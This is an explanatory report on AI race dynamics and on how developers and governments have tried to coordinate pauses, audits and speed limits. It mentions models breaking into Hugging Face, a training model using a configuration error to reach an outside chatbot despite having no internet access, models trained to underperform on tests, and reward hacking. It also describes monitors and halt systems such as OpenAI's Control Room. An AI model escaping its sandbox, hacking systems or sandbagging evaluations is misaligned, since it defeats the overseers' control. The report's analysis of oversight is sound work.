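Each state either pauses to make its AI safe or races. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. Four outcomes are possible. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust", a stag hunt, each state will pause only if it expects the other to. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races.

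Two equally capable states are in Trust when the harm from losing control falls between the following two limits, which come from the model's formulas.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race below | Both pause above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A pause is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage, because losing then hurts less. More uncertainty also helps, because cutting safety then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

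Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both behave alike. It will pause even if its rival races once the cost of losing control exceeds 1.4. The laggard races until the cost exceeds 3.6, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the result is Subversion. Above 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did.

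In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha used the model to criticise Amodei's essay, which proposes that the United States slow down and also widen its lead over China through measures such as chip controls. Sinha argued that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply doesn't make it more afraid. The formulas support Sinha, since with a wider gap the laggard must fear a catastrophe slightly more before it will pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar evidence in a repeated two-player race. Players chose between a safe move and an unsafe one that took them 1.5 times as far, and falling behind led them to make unsafe choices.

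The limits depend on debatable assumptions. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5%, two equal states would both race below a cost of about 2.9 and both pause above 5.2. The model also assumes that a state that pauses can still win later, so the results apply more to a temporary pause than to a permanent ban. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer account of the work from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions for a pause exist today as "a separate question".

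### What leaders say they want

Leaders' statements give some indication of the payoffs, which nobody can measure directly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). Five days later, President Trump answered calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*). At the end of the month, he said the race would have only a winner and a loser (MK.ru, *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа*, 2026).

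Bessent's remark implies a very low S, so the United States would need to be very sure that China would stop too before it stopped. Trump's remark implies a high T. He also said that winning would help deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Someone who believes this sees less danger in racing alone, which makes the game more like a prisoner's dilemma.

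Chinese statements are less revealing. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said Beijing was ready for dialogue with Washington about a channel for AI incidents, MK.ru reported. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, doesn't speak for the government, but he said China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. A country that mainly wants to stop its rival from winning could accept a pause it could verify.

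Public statements are weak evidence of payoffs. A government about to negotiate has reason to sound content to keep racing indefinitely. The Straits Times also noted that Bessent seemed to be addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that in November he described a dialogue with China on testing models and reporting serious incidents, but without a commitment to slow down.

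Among the companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the clearest indication of a stag hunt. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei said he "would prefer that". But a company could prefer a joint pause to a race in either game. The games differ in whether a company would still comply if it could cheat undetected, and a company planning to cheat is unlikely to say so.

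### Where the models are too simple

The models treat each state or company as a single actor with fixed aims. But Gruetzemacher, who designs simulations of the AI race, told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". Roussel and colleagues also mention the four-year presidential cycle. A government that may soon lose office has less reason to care about later cooperation. If this lowers its δ from 0.9 to 0.8, cheating with a payoff of 5 must be detected within three months instead of six to be deterred.

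Most of these models also have only two players. In a larger group, the condition on detection must hold for every member, so the one with the most to gain from cheating determines how fast the checks must be. An outsider that keeps racing also reduces what the members gain from complying. If R falls from 3 to 2 in the original example, the time allowed for detection drops from six months to two months. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk of disaster from 0% to 60%, even when nobody knows anyone's capability.

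The most serious objection is that the game may not repeat. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the first to build sufficiently powerful AI could keep its lead almost indefinitely, leaving the others no chance to retaliate. The threat of ending cooperation works only while the other parties can still catch up. If three months of secret training are enough to gain a permanent lead, detection within six months is too slow, however much the parties value the future.

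Even a smaller lasting advantage makes cheating harder to deter. If a cheater gets 2 per month after the others discover the cheating, instead of 1, they must discover it within three months to deter it. If the cheater gets 3, as much as it would have had by complying, no detection after the fact can deter it.

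## What have AI developers agreed to do together so far?

In early December 2026, no public agreement required real developers to stop training if a rival's model failed a test, as Ash's did. Developers had promised to publish safety policies, hire auditors and warn others of some dangers, but each still decided for itself what to train. The table compares these arrangements with the seven parts of a protocol, based on the parties' publications and news reports.

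| Arrangement | Parties | Parts it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Assist clause in OpenAI's charter (2018) | OpenAI alone | Notification, decision rule, verification, conditions for resuming, exit |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first, later 20 | A duty to notify rivals, decision rule, verification, exit |
| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement (2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Everything except notification |
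| Mutual testing (2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Everything except a single round of checks |
| Embedded evaluators (2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Everything except verification, and rivals don't see the results |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Trigger, notification, decision rule, conditions for resuming, exit |
| Paris call (November 2026) | Ten companies and several governments | A precise trigger, decision rule, conditions for resuming, exit |
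| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders | Decision rule, required action and exit, all still open |
| Handling of cryptographic weaknesses (December 2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI, consulting the US government | Decision rule, verification, conditions for ending secrecy, exit |

### Early steps

The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's charter, which says OpenAI will assist a careful rival that is close to building human-level AI. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of when this would apply, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was careful enough, so no rival could count on its help.

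In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common practices. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement on sharing information about flaws in models, threats such as attempted break-ins, and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum describes the agreement as a way to facilitate sharing, which is weaker than a duty to report. Members also don't have to act on warnings they receive.

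At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. One of the first signatories was Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, whereas only American companies signed the later White House Accord. But each company sets its own thresholds, so if two of them train equally dangerous models, one may have to stop while the other carries on.

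In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic examined four OpenAI models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found that one of them, o3, was better aligned than its own models, meaning it behaved more as its developers intended. Two others, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more vulnerable to simulated misuse.

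A company that publishes a result in its rival's favour gives some reason to trust its other results. But the stakes of these tests were low. The models were already publicly available, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) notes, so a bad result could no longer prevent their release. Using the tests to decide whether to release a model would require each company to show its main competitor an unreleased product, which is a much greater demand.

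### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies' own safety policies also depend on what rivals do, although the rivals have signed no agreement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

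Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) similarly says that some safeguards lose much of their value if only one developer adopts them. It therefore recommends them to the whole industry, and says that Google's own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

Anthropic's 2024 policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

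A reasonable argument for loosening safeguards is that a company achieves less by refusing to help with cyberattacks if criminals can already get the same help from another company's model. The argument is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each such model adds to the danger. If two badly guarded models each have an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%.

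Suppose OpenAI and three other developers all have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and one of the others releases a new model with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI's clause would then allow it to lower its own safeguards to 4 but not to 3. Because OpenAI has to stay above that rival, the clause can't start an endless decline in safeguards, but one careless developer is enough to trigger the clause. By contrast, Anthropic's 2026 promise to match better protection applies only if every rival with a highly capable model can make a strong safety case.

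### The White House Accord

The 2026 calls for a joint approach began with employees. More than 1,200 of them issued the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July, but it did not bind any company because employees can't commit their employers.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the US government's new official term for AI. The signatories were President Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

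The whole text is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. It describes four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
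2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives reports from everyone involved.

All these reports go to higher levels of the same company. The four layers don't require anyone to tell the other signatories, the government or the public what an auditor finds. They also don't specify any finding that would require a company to stop training a model.

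The Accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who each use a different test, and one auditor might accept controls that another would reject.

The Accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law". President Biden had also brokered voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

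The commitments don't seem to go much further than what the leading developers had already promised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. One reason may be that any company can veto the text of an agreement that needs everyone's signature. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should take responsibility for its own products. The Accord similarly states that every company is responsible for its own technology.

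The signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety thinks this could become the most important sentence in the document if it lets the signatories discuss safety without breaking competition law, but whether it does is unclear.

The agreement became somewhat more concrete on 3 December, when officials met the companies and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account:

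| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and "aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders can check whether a company meets these dates, for example whether it has an auditor on 31 December, but they can't check the quality of the audit in the same way. The first deadline falls three months after the signing, and Robinson said that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". A company could therefore meet every deadline and still release a new model before its auditor had started work.

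### Embedded evaluators

The third layer of the Accord can take several forms in practice. Outside testers have usually had a short time with a nearly finished model before its public release. They can question the model and see how it responds, but they may learn little about how the developer's staff already use it or about a more capable successor in training. An embedded evaluator stays inside the company and can follow a model from training through internal use to release.

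In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators permanent, "employee-level access" as the first step of a three-part plan, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. OpenAI had also said it would embed evaluators with employee-like access, according to the Center for AI Safety. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had started working with outside evaluators by late November.

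It is harder to tell how much these evaluators can see, because "employee-like" is an imprecise standard. An engineer who trains models has very different access from someone in sales, and a company that guards its weights well will keep most of its staff away from them. An evaluator who can read the logs of what models do inside the company, see plans for the next training run and interview staff in private could discover far more than one who can only use the same internal chatbot as everyone else. The promises are about access, which doesn't by itself give an evaluator any power to delay a release.

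Treating evaluators like employees also has a drawback. In October, the Los Angeles Times reported that three researchers said OpenAI had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". This is only their side of the dispute, but an evaluator whose contract the developer can end at any time has a similar reason to be cautious. To be independent, evaluators would need a contract that protects them after an unwelcome finding, and preferably payment from someone other than the developer.

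Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced evaluators as a check on themselves. In a joint protocol like the one between Ash, Birch and Cedar, evaluators also report to the other parties. If Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to use evaluators to check each other, they would have to agree to exchange at least a short report.

Congress may also make the practice compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public use. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

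### A planned standards body

On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. FINRA is private, but the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

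OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

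Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

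李 reports that the Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out what the developers' existing voluntary promises require in practice, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubt that it has enough resources.

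These tasks would fill gaps in the Accord, which requires an auditor without saying who qualifies as one. But the signatories are to hire their auditors by 31 December, and the body that would certify auditors may not exist until early 2027.

Membership is also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are not expected to be assessed in the first round, although they could be later if their models become capable enough. The Authority would write the tests that determine which models qualify for assessment. Some people in the industry fear that the three founders could use this power to keep competitors out.

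The body's enforcement powers had not been set out when Stan described the plan in late September. This matters more than the comparison with FINRA might suggest, because a broker that FINRA expels can lose the right to do business with the public, while a developer that left the Standards Authority would lose only a certificate, unless governments or large customers began to insist on one. 李 relays a broader objection from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

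The Standards Authority was apparently still only a plan in early December 2026. Its founders had hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. An online claim that it launched in early October would put the launch about three months ahead of schedule, and CNA's report on the White House's 3 December statement about auditors and minimum standards does not mention the Authority.

### Promises to warn and to shut down

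In November, ten AI companies and several governments signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories, while Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

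The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", and shut down their systems when things go wrong. The first Paris signatories therefore accepted a duty to notify others and an action to take in an emergency, both of which the Accord leaves out. With such a warning, Hugging Face could have learned in July whose model had broken into its systems.

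They also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers can compare different companies' models. The collection would be useful even if Google and Meta did not take part, because anyone could see what those companies had left out of their own assessments.

The Paris call is not binding, and a promise to shut down a system "when things go awry", in BetaKit's paraphrase, leaves the hardest judgement, when to do so, to the company that runs it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology researcher at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the statement's content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. An incident channel needs, at a minimum, someone to receive reports and a deadline for making them.

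### A joint decision about cryptography

The clearest case of two rivals handling a safety-critical decision together came from research on cryptography. It began in July 2026, when Anthropic, acting alone, published two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how large the full cipher's safety margin is. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little immediate danger.

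Anthropic and OpenAI treated their later findings differently. They consulted the US government about disclosure, and they said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December that they had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting the US government's most sensitive communications, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but the joint statement did not announce a pause. Under the agency's request, a small team in contact with it would do any further work, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

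At the meeting on 3 December, officials repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", CNA reported. The same week, the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. These statements can both be true, because replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government networks takes years, and an attacker can copy encrypted messages now to read them later.

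This decision was easier to make jointly than a pause in training would be, since a pause would put at risk the products the two companies compete on. Neither company was selling the findings, so withholding them cost little revenue. Each also had a reason to avoid blame for an attack that its publication made possible, and both could ask the same government agency for advice.

Even so, the arrangement is fragile, because other developers may find the same weaknesses without knowing that anyone else has. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

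Her objection is stronger against a long pause than against a short delay before publication. If defenders use a few months to replace a weak algorithm, the delay helps them even if someone else finds the flaw later. But a pause in research could leave them unaware of weaknesses that an attacker has already found. The two companies and the government may also disagree about when to end the publication delay. Either company could then publish on its own, as Anthropic did in July, unless the government has the legal power to stop it.

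## How would a joint pause or speed limit work?

The first detailed scheme for a joint pause in training was Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Under this scheme, when one developer's model fails a test, that developer pauses, the others pause related work, and all resume after adding safeguards and reaching safety thresholds.

The reach of a joint pause depends on what counts as "related" work. Suppose Ash's model fails the biology test while Birch is training a model of the same size that nobody has tested yet. If every large training run is related, one failure stops all of them. If only models that have failed the same test are related, Ash's failure has no effect on Birch, which can carry on until its own model fails. A workable definition would lie in between, such as all runs that have used at least as much compute as Ash's had when its model failed.

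Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a developer stop:

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public may never hear about the failed test |
| Collective agreement | A promise to the other developers | Each has to trust what its rivals report |
| Shared auditor | A contract with the auditor who tests everyone's models | A danger the auditor misses goes unnoticed everywhere |
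| Legal duty | The law | The duty ends at the border |

They thought the idea was promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law, which can prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

The events of summer 2026 came close to a trial of a voluntary joint pause. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic had also paused some of its training by 2 September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). But no public agreement linked the two pauses, so neither company could count on the other to stop for as long as it did.

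### Amodei's speed limits

In September Amodei gave two reasons for pacing. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. After embedded evaluators, the next step in his plan is for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He noted that some of this would need government support to be legal. (The last step is coordination with China.)

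In November Amodei proposed five principles for a US law, two of which would limit speed. One would let the government block the training or use of a model that reaches a capability threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The other principle is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei reasons that recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. Developers have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code that filters training data, and nobody wants to ban that. At the other extreme, an AI would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human understanding the process. A wait between generations gives people time to examine each model before it helps build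 the next.

A government agency could extend this period substantially. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic may also lengthen its own 14-day wait over time.

Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI may surpass people, and to raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would agree on the limits among themselves, whereas Amodei would put them into law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's plan doesn't specify the first limit, name anyone to verify it, or set a penalty for exceeding it.

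### What should the limit apply to?

Developers could slow down by limiting any of several quantities, and each limit leaves a way round it.

| What the parties limit | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|
| Compute used in training | Use more efficient methods, or let the finished model reason for longer |
| Accuracy at predicting text | Improve the model in later stages of training |
| Measured capability | Test the model with poor tools, or train it to do badly on the test |
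| Use of new models in research | Call the research safety work, or improve models in many small steps |
| Release dates | Keep the best model for internal use |
| Staff and chips for AI research | Replace staff with AI agents, or record experiments as product work |

A cap on training compute works best if models become more capable through larger training runs. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many laws relied on this assumption just as developers were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A cap of 10^26 operations would therefore not have restricted most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

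OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests limiting how well a model can predict text after pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes measuring this by log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics with a model that scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

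The attraction of this measure is that it can warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. But it misses whatever a model learns later through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. Pachocki acknowledges this, and Kaplan's reply shows how large the gap can be. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on log-perplexity and on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

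| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warned that such a limit could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores.

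In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that comparing companies is also difficult, because each trains and tests its models on different text and splits it into pieces differently. Each company would need to run the measurement on the same hidden text, and an outsider would have to make sure none of it had leaked into the training data.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models. These tests are closer to what people worry about, but they can be very imprecise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If rivals had agreed on a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model exceeded it. Combining capability tests with a limit on pretraining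 would still help, because a developer that avoids the limit by doing more reinforcement learning should see its capability score rise.

A waiting period applies to the use of a model, so it requires only a way to decide which models are new enough to count, not an exact score. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that in August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and had some part in more than 90% of it. The weak point is the exemption for safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could easily count as either.

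Limiting release dates would protect the public from misuse of a new model but would do little to slow research, because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the recent acceleration became clear only when METR's data on Anthropic included unreleased models. A company that can't release a model might even use the chips that would have served customers for research instead.

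A limit on staff already looks outdated because it would not cover AI agents. Anthropic counted more than 30,000 of them working at the same time on its internal research and engineering platform, Infobae reported. A limit on the chips used for AI research would affect both the agents and the experiments they run. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers this kind of cap. The cap would be hard to enforce where one data centre runs both experiments and products, but it would act directly on the process that the parties want to slow.

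### Two companies that stopped alone

OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of the company's most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). During training, one model had used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access.

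OpenAI also had AI agents attack its own training systems, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When training resumed, the models had no internet access.

Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began.

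In November OpenAI introduced a central halt system called Control Room. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each research job receives an identification number, and the system that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the job can no longer get output from a model. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough.

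Deciding to stop a run can take longer than stopping it. Under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must pause the run if they can't. The two steps could take up to an hour, although the monitoring model can also order a stop itself, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

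Several developers could connect similar switches to a joint protocol, so that a valid vote would stop work at all of them. Control Room would not be enough, because it works by blocking a model's output. That would stop reinforcement learning, which uses the output, but not pretraining, so the parties would need another way to halt a pretraining run.

Anthropic's delay is longer but covers less of its work. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.

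The delay was public before Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches noticed that Anthropic had mentioned it in a list of risks for investors, part of a stock-market filing on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the filing is some evidence that the delay is real.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The AI Futures Project's estimates cover only the pretraining delay and the waiting period.

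### How much time does a delay buy?

The pretraining delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to the median estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland adds that the AI Futures Project thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The model simulates a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, and the research produces better AI. One input is the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. If that time is one month and the other settings are standard, the model predicts that AI will be able to automate all AI research by January 2027, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. The input is uncertain, since METR's range for the length of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 alone can complete spans almost four doublings.

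Postponing a single pretraining run changes little in a loop like this, because Anthropic's researchers and their AI agents continue to find better methods during the delay. A run postponed from November to January can therefore produce a better model than it would have on schedule.

A cruder calculation gives a longer delay. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms. If Anthropic kept all of that progress but lost six weeks of the rest, it would fall behind by 8 to 17 days. That is several times Lifland's estimate but much less than six weeks.

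A joint delay would add more time than a delay by one developer because the others could not overtake the one that waits. Suppose three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, would reach a dangerous capability in 100, 110 and 150 days. If only Ash stops all its work for 30 days, Birch reaches the capability first, on day 110. The public gains ten days and Ash loses its lead. If all three stop for 30 days, nobody reaches it before day 130, and Ash stays ahead.

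A joint pause works only if the developers stop the research that drives AI progress. If every developer postponed pretraining but continued its other research, as Anthropic did, the industry might still gain only days of extra time. The joint delay would mostly spare Anthropic the disadvantage of going first.

Waiting periods do better because they apply to every new model. Suppose research goes 25% faster with the new model than with the old one. In a 14-day wait, the developer does work that the new model would have finished in 11.2 days, and so loses 2.8 days. A 75-day wait costs 15 days. The developer loses this time again with each generation, and loses more if later models bring larger improvements. The AI Futures Project's more detailed model gives these median delays:

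| Waiting period for every new model | Delay until AI automates all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, however small. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so developers could shorten the real delay by improving their models gradually. Lifland also stresses that these figures are medians from wide ranges.

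### Would outsiders catch up?

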